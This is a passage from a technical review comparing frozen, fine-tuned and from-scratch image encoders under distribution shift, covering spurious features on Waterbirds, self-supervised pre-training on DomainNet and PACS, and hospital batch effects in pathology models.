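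A separate test did freeze the encoder from the start. An ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a head fitted on balanced Waterbirds images, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. A large network pre-trained on ImageNet-22k reached 94.0% frozen and 94.3% fine-tuned. The researchers note that many of the bird species in Waterbirds are also ImageNet-22k classes, and they advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. On CelebA, where the classes overlap less with those used in pre-training, the best frozen encoder reached 88.3% and the best fine-tuned one 92.2%.

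By contrast, Hamidieh and colleagues' SimSiam encoder, trained only on the biased Waterbirds images, reached 48.3%. The ImageNet encoders had seen a far wider range of images, in which birds appear against more than two kinds of background. Whether a new head is enough therefore depends heavily on the encoder's training data, and a self-supervised encoder trained only on biased source images can lack the features the head needs.

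### Removing the misleading features

If some frozen features mainly encode the background, one could delete them and fit the head on the biased training images as usual. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried this on Waterbirds with three encoders, including the self-supervised DINOv2, in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*.

The first method needs a mask that marks the bird in every training image. It estimates how strongly each pixel affects a feature's value, then scores the feature by subtracting the average effect of background pixels from that of bird pixels. Features with a high score depend mostly on the bird. With a 50-layer ImageNet encoder, keeping the 100 highest-scoring of 2,048 features raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%.

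The method failed on DINOv2, where removing features made the results worse. Each DINOv2 feature apparently mixes information about the bird and the background. Deleting features works only if the two kinds of information are in different features. In the cow example, an encoder could output shape + ground and shape − ground instead of shape and ground. Deleting either feature would then leave the other mixed, although a head could recover the shape by adding the two features.

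The second method therefore looks for better combinations of features. It multiplies the features by a matrix that splits them into three parts: one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background, and a remainder needed to reconstruct the original features. A penalty discourages overlap between the bird and background parts. A head on the bird part reached 78.7% with the ImageNet encoder. Reducing this part to its 20 main directions raised the score to 81.7%, close to the 82.9% that Darbinyan and colleagues obtained with heads trained on test images with balanced backgrounds. On DINOv2, using the bird part also worked better than deleting features.

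However, this second method avoids a separate balanced dataset by repeating images from the small groups until all groups are equally large, which requires knowing the background of every training image. The frozen ImageNet network in the 2022 comparison reached 88.2%, so 82.9% is not a ceiling for this type of encoder. That network probably did better because its head had a penalty on the weights and averaged ten fits, while Darbinyan and colleagues fitted their heads without any penalty.

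### When training mixes the features beyond repair

A new head can reweight the features but can't separate information that the encoder has merged. If the encoder in the noisy cow example outputs just one feature, 0.2 × shape + 0.8 × ground, its values without the noise are 1 for a cow on grass, 0.6 for a camel on grass, −0.6 for a cow on sand and −1 for a camel on sand. A linear head can only set a threshold on this feature, and every threshold gets at least one of the four groups wrong, even if the head is trained on balanced data.

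*Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses when supervised training produces such mixtures. Its model is a linear network with two layers and unlimited data. The label equals the core feature plus noise with variance η²core, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with variance η²spu. The lowest training loss gives the core feature a share of

α = η²spu / (η²core + η²spu)

and the spurious feature the remaining 1 − α. With variances of 0.4 and 0.1, α is 0.2, which gives the mixture above. To recover the label from a mixture with a small α, a retrained head has to scale the feature up, and this also scales up the noise from the spurious part.

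The paper proves that last-layer retraining works well when the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. After long training, the target error is at most 1 + η²core/η²spu times the lowest possible error. With noise variances of 0.1 for the core feature and 0.4 for the spurious one, that bound is 1.25 times. If the variances are swapped, the guarantee no longer applies, and the error can be three or more times the lowest possible.

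Waterbirds normally has no core noise, because the bird always determines the label. The background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the training images. To create core noise, the researchers changed some of the labels. With no labels changed, supervised training of an ImageNet encoder raised the worst-group accuracy of a new, balanced head by 1.8 points. With 6% changed, the training reduced accuracy, and with 10% it did so by 5.5 points. The turning point was close to the 5% noise in the background, as the theory predicts.

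The proposed remedy freezes some of the features before training starts:

1. Run the source images through the pre-trained encoder and use principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to find the main directions of variation in its features.
2. Freeze these directions as part of the final feature set, by default a quarter of it.
3. Train a second copy of the encoder on the source labels to supply the other features.
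4. Fit a new head on both parts, using held-out data in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for different frozen shares. The groups here are the two backgrounds, so the numbers are not comparable with the four-group results above.

| Changed labels | Nothing frozen | A quarter frozen | Half frozen | Everything frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
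| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

The fully frozen encoder scored about 93% at every noise level, because the source labels never changed it. Full freezing lowered the score by 1.8 points when the labels were clean and raised it by 5.5 when 10% were wrong. On CelebA, partial freezing gained only 0.3 points on average. On both datasets, the method performed better than two robust training methods that concentrate on misclassified images, which may simply have wrong labels.

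This is good evidence that freezing can protect useful features from noisy labels, but only indirect evidence about BYOL, because the frozen features came from an encoder trained with ImageNet labels. Only the selection of directions was unsupervised. The researchers note that the selection would not work on an encoder with random weights. If unsupervised learning failed to find the core feature, the method would do no better than ordinary training.

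### Many heads on one encoder

In the example with features of different sizes, countless heads fitted the source equally well, and training produced only one of them. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) looked for such alternative heads on Camelyon17. They took a network that earlier researchers had trained from scratch on the tissue slides, froze its encoder, and trained 12 linear heads at once.

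Different random starts alone produced nearly identical heads. The researchers therefore added a penalty for each pair of heads with weights w₁ and w₂:

cos²(w₁, w₂) = (w₁·w₂)² / (‖w₁‖²‖w₂‖²)

The penalty is 0 when two heads' weights are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. On its own, it can push heads apart in directions in which the features of real images hardly vary, so that the heads have different weights but make the same predictions. To prevent this, the method first projects the weights onto the main directions in which the features vary.

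| Heads on the frozen encoder | Accuracy at the test hospital |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.4% |
| Best of 12, with penalty | 74.6% |
| Best of 12, with penalty and projection | 81.6% |
| The same, after further training and combining heads | 82.5% |

So the encoder contained features that work at the new hospital, but the ordinary head used them poorly. Other encoders trained on the same slides gave similar relative gains, although final accuracy depended strongly on the encoder.

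Accuracy at the familiar hospitals didn't show which head was best. Some heads did worse than the ordinary one at the test hospital, and the best head there was usually not the best at another new hospital. The figures in the table assume someone picks the best head using labels from the test hospital. Teney and colleagues found that 1% of that hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, would be enough, because accuracy on this sample correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. The diversification methods that Benoit and colleagues tested have the same selection problem.

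### Moving the head to an earlier layer

Uselis and Oh found that heads on earlier layers did better than heads on the last layer on coloured digits. They also ran this comparison on the networks published with last-layer retraining, fitting every head on the original biased training images. On Waterbirds, a new head on the last layer reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, and a head on the best earlier layer reached 87.1%. The gap was much larger on CelebA, where the accuracies were 56.0% and 82.0%.

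On Waterbirds, the second-to-last layer didn't contain noticeably more information than the last. Heads trained on balanced data reached 93.9% on the last layer and 94.0% on the second-to-last, while heads trained on the biased data reached 79.4% and 86.7%. The core feature was available in both layers, but heads trained on the biased data used it more effectively in the second-to-last.

This may be because the network has memorised each of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land by the end of training, so that its last layer places them with the other waterbirds. Fitting a head on those images then does little to reduce the weight of the background, even though the last layer still places new waterbirds on land away from the other waterbirds. Uselis and Oh's distance measurements fit this account. On the face datasets, new images from the rare groups lay further from the training images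 of the same group in the last layer than in earlier ones.

The gains were much smaller under other shifts. Moving the head added 2 to 5 points on average under blur, noise and other corruptions of CIFAR-10, but only 0.3 points on ImageNet-R. Source accuracy was highest at the last layer, so it can't replace the labelled target data that Uselis and Oh used to choose a layer.

All these networks had trained on the biased labels, which would make their last layers overspecialised. An encoder that never sees the source labels can't memorise their exceptions, but its last layers may specialise in the pre-training data. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues tested this in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), using a frozen vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. They fitted heads at eight points inside each of its 12 blocks, for 11 datasets. The less a dataset resembled the pre-training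 images, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. When they fine-tuned the encoder on the dataset first, the last layers were best.

The position within a block mattered too. Each block ends with a small network that quadruples the number of features, applies a nonlinear function and then reduces the number again. The table compares heads on the expanded features with heads on the block's final output, using the best block in each case.

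| Dataset | Block output | Expanded features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with motion blur | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| DomainNet sketches | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Flowers | 96.6% | 91.6% |

The expanded features were better on blurred, noisy and drawn images and worse on clean photographs. Some of the gain may come from giving the head four times as many features. Odonnat and colleagues trained and tested each head on the same kind of image, such as sketches, so their results show which frozen features suit an unfamiliar kind of image, but not whether a head trained on photographs would work on sketches.

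### What each remedy needs

Every remedy that improved accuracy under a source-to-target shift used some information beyond the ordinary source labels.

| Remedy | Extra information |
|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out images with labels for both the class and the cue |
| Deleting background features | A mask of the object in every training image |
| Splitting the features | The cue's value in every training image |
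| *Freeze then Train* | Labelled held-out images in which the cue is balanced |
| Many heads | Some labelled target images, to choose a head |
| Earlier layers | Labelled images from outside the training distribution, to choose a layer |

When the misleading cue is known, as with the ground under a cow, the extra images need not come from the target domain. A few hundred photographs of cows and camels on both kinds of ground would do. At a new hospital, the misleading cue may be unknown, which rules out balancing the data for it. Labelled slides from that hospital are then the safer source of information, and Teney and colleagues' result suggests that a small number could be enough to choose among existing heads.

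On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the fault lay in the head, at least for encoders pre-trained on ImageNet. The features were at least partly at fault when the encoder had learned without labels from only the biased images, when the core feature was much harder to learn than a perfect cue, or when the labels were noisier than the cue. Freezing a pre-trained encoder protects its features from noisy labels but doesn't correct a head fitted on biased labels.

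## Frozen, fine-tuned or trained from scratch

Freezing an encoder protects its features from noisy source labels but stops them from adapting to the source images. Weighing these effects requires comparing three networks on the same unseen domain: a frozen self-supervised encoder with a source-trained head, the same encoder after fine-tuning, and a network trained from scratch. Yu and colleagues tested all three on DomainNet, where the fine-tuned encoder did best and the frozen one worst. Most other studies leave out at least one of the three.

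### Self-supervised and random starting weights

In *Improving out-of-distribution generalization via multi-task self-supervised pretraining*, Albuquerque, Naik and colleagues (2020) compared three sets of starting weights for AlexNet, an early convolutional network: random weights, weights pretrained on ImageNet with labels, and weights pretrained on the same images without labels. They then trained each whole network on three domains of PACS or VLCS and tested it on the fourth, so none of the encoders stayed frozen.

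Their three self-supervised tasks are older than BYOL. In the first, the network predicts how far the researchers have rotated an image. In the second, called DeepCluster, an algorithm sorts the images into clusters and the network predicts each image's cluster. In the third, the network reconstructs the output of filters that pick out edges. The table shows the best combination for each benchmark, which was all three tasks for PACS and the first two for VLCS.

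| Target domain | Random start | ImageNet labels | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 70.1% | 87.2% | 84.3% |
| PACS, art paintings | 45.2% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.6% | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 53.5% | 55.6% | 63.9% |
| PACS, average | 55.6% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| VLCS, average | 59.9% | 70.7% | 69.8% |

Pre-training, with or without labels, beat training from scratch by about 10 points or more on average. On sketches, pre-training with labels added only 2 points, while pre-training without them added 10. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that their label-free tasks favour edges and shapes, which sketches still have, over texture, which sketches lack.

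But these figures are the best accuracy each network reached on the target domain at any point in training, and in practice nobody would know when to stop. When the researchers chose the stopping point by source accuracy instead, the self-supervised result on sketches fell from 63.9% to 57.5%. The PACS average then comes to 67.7% (the paper gives 65.2%, which doesn't match its four numbers). They give no such figure for their label-trained network, so it is doubtful that the self-supervised network really beat it on PACS. The lead over training from scratch is much larger and probably real, though much of it may come from the amount of data, since PACS has fewer than 10,000 images and ImageNet has over a million.

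### BYOL on unseen styles

A stricter test uses no outside images for pre-training. In *Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) pre-trained encoders on unlabelled images from the source domains, trained them on some or all of the source labels, and tested them on domains absent from both stages. In the main experiment, an 18-layer convolutional network learned from 19,102 DomainNet photographs, paintings and sketches in 20 classes and was tested on clip art, infographics and quick doodles of the same classes.

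Zhang and colleagues call the baseline with random starting weights "ERM" in their tables. With 1% or 5% of the labels, they trained only the head, so ERM uses random features and BYOL is a frozen encoder. With 10% or more, they trained the whole network, so ERM is trained from scratch and BYOL is fine-tuned. The table gives average accuracy on the three unseen styles. DARLING is their own method.

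| Source labels | What they train | Random start | BYOL | MoCo-v2 | SimCLR-v2 | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Head | 4.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| 5% | Head | 7.5% | 6.9% | 17.2% | 20.7% | 23.0% |
| 10% | Encoder and head | 10.5% | 9.7% | 19.7% | 23.1% | 23.9% |
| 100% | Encoder and head | 31.9% | 32.9% | 39.0% | 42.3% | 46.2% |

Frozen BYOL features were no better than random ones, and with 1% of the labels neither was better than guessing, which gives 5% accuracy with 20 classes. With all the labels, BYOL scored one point higher than training from scratch.

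The result doesn't depend on which styles serve as targets. Harary, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Generalization by Learning a Bridge Across Domains*, combined these numbers with those from the reverse experiment, in which the other three styles were unseen. Averaged over all six styles, BYOL scored 5.3% and random features 5.9% with 1% of the labels. With 5% of the labels, BYOL scored 7.5% and random features 6.9%. On PACS with all the labels, BYOL scored lower than training from scratch, 28.5% against 30.3%.

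### Why BYOL gained so little

A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, although 19,000 images is very few for a method originally tested on ImageNet. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained on classes that didn't appear in the labelled task and raised the number of images from 42,265 to 91,782. SimCLR-v2 improved from 49.4% to 52.5%, while BYOL stayed at 37%, about 2 points above training from scratch.

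Another possible cause is that the encoders learned to record style. Zhang and colleagues make this argument for contrastive methods such as SimCLR. For example, an encoder might have to match two views of a sketch when the other candidates are one different sketch and six photographs. If it records only whether an image is a sketch, and nothing about what the image shows, the first view has a similarity of 1 to both the matching view and the other sketch, and 0 to the photographs. With τ = 0.5, the loss is 1.03, about half the 2.08 that comes from guessing among the eight candidates.

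Kalibhat, Sharpe and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations To Multi-Domain Setups*, saw this happen in a simple case. They tinted each CIFAR-10 image red or green at random and trained SimCLR on the result. A linear head on the features reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 90.2% on untinted images. The images' representations split into a red cluster and a green one, and the features that responded most strongly to red cars hardly overlapped with those that responded most strongly to green cars.

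This argument fits BYOL less well, since BYOL never pushes different images apart, and SimCLR, which does, scored much higher in the same tests. BYOL can still learn style because both views of a sketch are sketches, so style helps to predict one view from the other. Scalbert, Vakalopoulou and Couzinié-Devy (2024), in *Towards Domain-Invariant Self-Supervised Learning with Batch Styles Standardization*, add that methods which avoid collapse by spreading a batch of images across the feature space may group them by style.

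The training settings may matter as much as either of these. Zhang and colleagues used one pre-training learning rate for all methods and took their augmentations from MoCo-v2, which may not suit BYOL. They trained the head for only 30 passes at a learning rate of 0.001. One per cent of the labels is 191 images, so if the batches were as large as in pre-training (1,024 images), each pass was a single update and the head received only 30. A head trained this little would have barely changed, so it would be expected to score at or slightly below the guessing rate.

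BYOL did much better in Kalibhat and colleagues' experiments. They pre-trained a small vision transformer with BYOL on the photographs, sketches and cartoons of PACS, froze it, and fitted a linear head. The model scored 58.1% on the unseen paintings, whereas Zhang and colleagues' BYOL network reached 23.7% even with all the labels and full fine-tuning. The different architectures could contribute to this gap, but BYOL features clearly don't always give single-figure accuracy.

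Thirty passes are also few for a network that starts from random weights. When Zhang and colleagues pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and then used CIFAR-10, with different image corruptions at each stage, BYOL reached 56.4% on unseen corruptions and training from scratch reached only 34.4%. An 18-layer network can learn CIFAR-10 far better than that with longer training, so part of BYOL's 22-point lead probably reflects a faster start.

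### Making the features ignore style

If style is the problem, one remedy is to make it useless during pre-training. DARLING does this by comparing each image mainly with others from its own domain. In the example above, the candidates would then be eight sketches, and an encoder that records only style would have a loss of 2.08, the same as guessing. With all the labels on DomainNet, DARLING reached 46.2% accuracy, 3.9 points above SimCLR-v2 and 14.3 above training from scratch. The method requires a domain label for each training image.

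Harary and colleagues' method, BrAD, uses edges to link domains. It converts every image into something like an edge drawing and trains the encoder to produce matching features for the image and its drawing. It discards the conversion step after training. A linear head on the frozen encoder, trained with 5% of the labels, averaged 37.8% accuracy over the six unseen DomainNet styles, compared with 24.8% for DARLING and 6.9% for random features.

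That comparison may favour BrAD, because Scalbert and colleagues list it among the methods that start from ImageNet weights. Harary and colleagues' breakdown of the method is more informative, because part of it doesn't use those weights. It used one labelled source image per class and assigned each target image the label of its nearest neighbours. Ordinary MoCo-v2 scored 16.8%. Keeping a separate store of negatives for each domain and training the edge features to hide their domain raised this to 20.6%. Adding a simple edge detector raised it to 31.5%, and learning the edge conversion raised it to 34.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the edges themselves. However, pre-training in this test included unlabelled images from the target domains, so the encoder had already seen their styles.

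Scalbert and colleagues' method doesn't need domain labels. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The strengths of the waves carry much of the style, and their positions carry most of the shapes. The method picks one image at random from each batch and copies the strengths of its longest waves to all the others, so the whole batch has roughly the same style. SimCLR pre-trained in this way, without ImageNet weights, reached 44.9% on PACS with 1% of the labels and a frozen encoder, and 70.2% with all the labels and full fine-tuning. For random starts, they quote 13.8% and 30.3% from Zhang and colleagues.

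Most of the improvement seems to come from varying the styles, and less from making each batch uniform. SimCLR already reached 42.0% and 66.6% when each image received its own random style.

For BYOL itself, the best evidence comes from Kalibhat and colleagues, who reserve 24 of the encoder's 384 features for information about the domain and train the rest so that another network can't tell the domain from them. With the encoder frozen, their method raised accuracy from 58.1% to 62.7% on unseen PACS paintings and from 50.7% to 55.9% on unseen DomainNet clip art. These are useful gains, but without a network trained from scratch for comparison, we can't tell how much BYOL contributed to the original accuracy.

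### How fine-tuning can damage good features

The best-known argument for freezing comes from Kumar and colleagues' 2022 paper. Their theory covers a network with two linear layers, an encoder B and a head v, which predicts v·Bx for an input x. If the loss is the squared error, its gradient with respect to B for one example is

2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

The update is a multiple of xᵀ, so fine-tuning changes the encoder B only in directions that occur in the source inputs and leaves it unchanged in every other direction. The theorem from Cohen-Wang and colleagues uses the same fact. The update also depends on the head v. Fine-tuning normally starts with a random head, which makes large errors at first, and those errors push the features in the head's random direction.

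The head then adjusts to the altered features, while target images still produce some of the old ones. The two no longer match.

In a small example, each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. The pre-trained encoder already outputs x₁ + x₂ as its single feature, so the head only has to multiply it by 1. In the source images, x₂ is always 0. If the head starts at 0 and fine-tuning takes small steps, both layers change until their product is right for the source, with the encoder's weight on x₁ at 1.27 and the head at 0.79. On a target input of (0, 1), the encoder still outputs 1, so the network predicts 0.79 when the answer is 1. Linear probing would have kept the encoder fixed and moved the head to 1, giving correct predictions in both domains.

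Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to probe first and then fine-tune. In the example, the error is zero after probing, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In a real network some error remains, but fine-tuning starts from a reasonable head, so the features move much less.

They tested the three procedures on ten shifts, using encoders trained without class labels, either with MoCo or on captioned images. These are the average accuracies.

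| Procedure | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On average, the frozen encoder was 2.2 points worse on the source and 6.9 points better on the target. About a third of that target gain comes from DomainNet, where a frozen version of CLIP reached 79.7% and the fine-tuned one 55.5%. Without DomainNet, the gain is 5.0 points. Fine-tuning did better on the two target sets closest to their source, the re-collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as the theory predicts, because such images contain few directions that fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

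The argument also assumes that the pre-trained features are good for the target. If they are poor, there is little for freezing to protect.

### When fine-tuning improves the features

Zhao, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization*, found fine-tuning better than freezing. They tested two 50-layer networks pre-trained on ImageNet, one with labels and one with the self-supervised method SwAV, on unseen domains of five benchmarks: VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. The averages in the first row are calculated from their results for each benchmark.

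| Procedure | ImageNet labels | SwAV |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 56.6% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 62.8% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 64.1% | 64.9% |

Freezing SwAV lowered its score by 6.6 points on average. Freezing made almost no difference on OfficeHome (63.0% against 63.1%) or VLCS, but on PACS the frozen encoder reached 69.3% and the fine-tuned one 84.7%.

The two studies disagree even on DomainNet, where frozen SwAV scored 33.0% and fine-tuned SwAV 42.4%. The difference in encoders probably explains most of the disagreement. CLIP learned from web images that include many drawings, so its features for drawings were already good and fine-tuning could mainly harm them. SwAV learned from ImageNet, which is nearly all photographs, so it could gain more from the paintings and cartoons among the labelled images. Zhao and colleagues also trained on several domains at once,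 which means fine-tuning leaves fewer feature directions unchanged.

The table shows no general advantage for self-supervised pre-training either. After fine-tuning, SwAV was 1.2 points behind the label-trained network, mostly because of OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning suppressing what they call silent features, which distinguish images within a class but contribute little to predicting the source labels. They argue that self-supervised encoders have more of these features. For example, colour separates basketballs from tennis balls in photographs, so fine-tuning does little to preserve texture, which would be the better guide in sketches without colour.

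In their model, the error on the target is

F( −(a² + γb²) / (σ√(a² + b²)) )

where a and b are the strengths of the dominant and the silent features after training, σ is the noise, and F is the cumulative normal distribution. The number γ says how informative the silent features are in the target compared with the source. Take a = 1 and σ = 1. If training removes the silent features (b = 0), the error is 15.9%. Keeping them at b = 0.5 lowers the error to 5.9% if they are three times as informative in the target as in the source (γ = 3), but raises it to 25.1% if they point the wrong way there (γ = −1). With these numbers, keeping them pays off whenever γ is above about 0.47.

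So silent features can help or harm, and we can't tell from the model alone which will happen with real images. The best evidence for the explanation is that probing before fine-tuning raised SwAV's average by 2.1 points and the label-trained network's by only 0.1. But Terra Incognita accounted for more than half of SwAV's gain, and results on that dataset varied by up to 3 points between runs.

Zhao and colleagues' full method, STEP, also averages the network's weights over the course of training. It reached 67.8% with SwAV, 67.1% with MoCo-v2 and 66.6% with the label-trained network. Barlow Twins, which like BYOL uses no negative examples, reached 65.1%, so the benefit doesn't extend to every self-supervised encoder. Zhao and colleagues did not test BYOL.

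The study's results call for caution for two reasons. The researchers chose the learning rates and other settings by accuracy on the target domain. They also trained STEP with learning rates of at least 0.0001 but reproduced the older methods with rates of at most 0.00005, so some of STEP's lead over those methods may come from its higher learning rates.

### Few labels and unlabelled target images

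Freezing the encoder leaves only a head to train, which has far fewer weights than a whole network. This may be safer when labels are few, but the results so far don't settle the question. In Zhang and colleagues' tables, SimCLR-v2 beat random features by about 10 points with 1% of the DomainNet labels and beat training from scratch by about 10 points with all of them, and the two gaps aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ.

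Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) studied pre-trained networks with small labelled sets more systematically in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. No single pre-trained network was the most robust across datasets, and some methods that improved robustness with plenty of labels failed to do so with few. How well a pre-trained network does on a large labelled dataset is therefore a weak guide to how well it will do on a small one.

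Unlabelled images from the target domain can help more than extra source labels. The 2021 extension of the WILDS benchmark includes a test of SwAV on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals. The network was pre-trained on unlabelled slides from the target hospital, then fine-tuned on the source labels. It reached 91.4% accuracy at that hospital, compared with 82.0% for a network trained from scratch with the same augmentations. Shi and colleagues, who pre-trained on source slides only, found no comparable benefit for BYOL with a source-trained head.

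The same method helped little on the satellite images in FMoW, where accuracy in the worst region rose from 35.7% to 36.3%. On wildlife camera images, it lowered the score from 32.2 to 29.0. That score is an average over species, with rare and common species counted equally. For both datasets, the comparison network started from ImageNet weights, so the extra pre-training was measured against a stronger baseline than on Camelyon17.

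### Larger frozen encoders

Most of the encoders above learned from a million images or fewer. Frozen encoders have since become much stronger. *DINOv3* (2025) reports these accuracies for linear heads trained on ImageNet, using the largest model of each generation.

| Test set | Frozen DINOv2 | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 81.1% | 91.1% |
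| ImageNet Sketch | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions) | 66.4% | 79.0% |

DINOv3 gained only 1.1 points over DINOv2 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A head trained only on ImageNet labels can evidently work well on drawings if the encoder is good enough, which seems to conflict with the view that source-trained heads always fail to use the information a frozen encoder has kept. But DINOv3 is several times larger than DINOv2 and learned from more than ten times as many images. The comparison includes no fine-tuned version or network trained from scratch, so it can't show how much freezing contributed.

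*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) holds the pre-training data fixed and changes only the loss. It replaces MoCo-v3's usual contrastive loss, which scores each image separately, with one that ranks all pairs of images in a batch together, so similarities have to be comparable across images. The researchers trained vision transformers of two sizes with each loss, froze them, and measured accuracy on ImageNet and three shifted versions of it.

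With the larger transformer and a linear head, the new loss did slightly worse than the old one on ImageNet but about as well or better on the shifted sets. Gains were larger when the classifier used nearest neighbours instead of a linear head, because a linear head can correct for uneven similarities by itself. These networks were also all frozen and self-supervised.

### The comparisons side by side

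Only the first row of this table includes all three networks. Where a row gives several accuracies, they are in the same order as the networks. All accuracies are measured on target data.

| Study | Networks compared | Data | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | MoCo-v2 frozen; MoCo-v2 fine-tuned; from scratch | DomainNet, six styles | 17.5%; 39.3%; 33.3% |
| Albuquerque and colleagues | Self-supervised, fine-tuned; label-trained, fine-tuned; from scratch | PACS | 69.3%; 67.3%; 55.6% |
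| Zhang and colleagues, 5% of labels | BYOL frozen; random features | DomainNet, three styles | 6.9%; 7.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, all labels | BYOL fine-tuned; from scratch | DomainNet, three styles | 32.9%; 31.9% |
| Harary and colleagues, 5% of labels | BrAD frozen; random features | DomainNet, six styles | 37.8%; 6.9% |
| Scalbert and colleagues, all labels | SimCLR with uniform batch styles, fine-tuned; from scratch | PACS | 70.2%; 30.3% |
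| Kalibhat and colleagues | BYOL frozen, with separate domain features; BYOL frozen | PACS, paintings | 62.7%; 58.1% |
| Kumar and colleagues | MoCo or CLIP, frozen; fine-tuned; probed, then fine-tuned | Ten shifts | 66.2%; 59.3%; 68.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | SwAV frozen; fine-tuned; probed, then fine-tuned | Five benchmarks | 56.2%; 62.8%; 64.9% |
| WILDS extension | SwAV fine-tuned, with unlabelled target slides; from scratch | Camelyon17 | 91.4%; 82.0% |
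| *DINOv3* | DINOv3 frozen; DINOv2 frozen | ImageNet Sketch | 71.3%; 65.4% |
| *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* | MoCo-v3 frozen, with new loss; with usual loss | Three shifted ImageNet sets | New loss level or ahead |

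## Tests in medicine, sensing and robotics

Most of the comparisons so far used photographs and drawings, where anyone can see what changed between the domains. Tissue slides and radar recordings can differ between domains in ways that people don't notice. Few studies in these fields include a network trained from scratch, so their results provide only limited evidence about the four views.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

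Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and even the largest pathology encoders, which learn without labels from a million or more slides, pick up these differences. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, froze nine pathology encoders and trained linear heads to tell which hospital a small patch of tissue came from. On Camelyon16, a set of lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals, the heads were almost perfect. Most still scored above 97% when the stain colours were standardised first, so colour alone doesn't explain the result.

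An encoder could record the hospital and still give more weight to the disease. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured which of the two dominates. They took 2,000 patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features, and then added up two counts over all patches:

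robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

The score is the number of a patch's neighbours that share its cancer type divided by the number that share its centre, so 30 and 40 neighbours give 0.75. Of the ten encoders designed for general use in pathology, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, while its predecessor, Phikon, scored 0.84.

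The index needs to be read alongside accuracy, because an encoder with useless features can score well on it. If an encoder recorded neither cancer type nor centre, 21% of neighbours in de Jong and colleagues' dataset would match on each, given the dataset's composition. The encoder would therefore score 1, which is higher than nine of the ten encoders.

A model with a good index can still encode the hospital in its features. A logistic-regression head on Virchow2's features identified the hospital with 95.7% accuracy and the cancer type with 78.6%. For Phikon-v2, the figures were 99.3% and 83.0%.

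Later work extended the test to more encoders. PathoROB, a benchmark published in June 2026, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose members helped to build it, heads on 20 frozen encoders could identify the source hospital with 88–98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that encoders scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on PathoROB's robustness index and that none was fully robust. Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69).

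### When the diagnosis depends on the hospital

A hospital signature does little harm if every hospital supplies the same mix of healthy and diseased tissue. Kömen and colleagues therefore varied the mix when training linear heads to detect tumour in Camelyon16 patches. They always used 15,000 patches from each hospital, but raised the first hospital's share of tumour patches from 50% to 67%, 83% and 100%, and lowered the second hospital's share to match. In the test set, all the tumour patches came from the second hospital and all the healthy patches from the first.

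When the first hospital's share is 83%, a head that ignored the tissue and called everything from that hospital a tumour would get 83% of the training patches right and every test patch wrong. The real heads behaved partly like this. Their test accuracy was above 90% with balanced training data, had already dropped markedly at 83%, and fell below the 50% expected from guessing when hospital and diagnosis matched perfectly.

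At 83%, the training data still contain 2,500 patches of each rare combination, so the shift is in-support. Pre-training on many hospitals did not remove the bias, which fits the rule Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed for fine-tuned networks. The result also fits the view that label-free encoders keep more information about the input, because here they keep information about both the tumour and the hospital, and the head uses both. The experiment can't show whether pre-training helped or hurt, since it includes neither a network trained from scratch nor random features.

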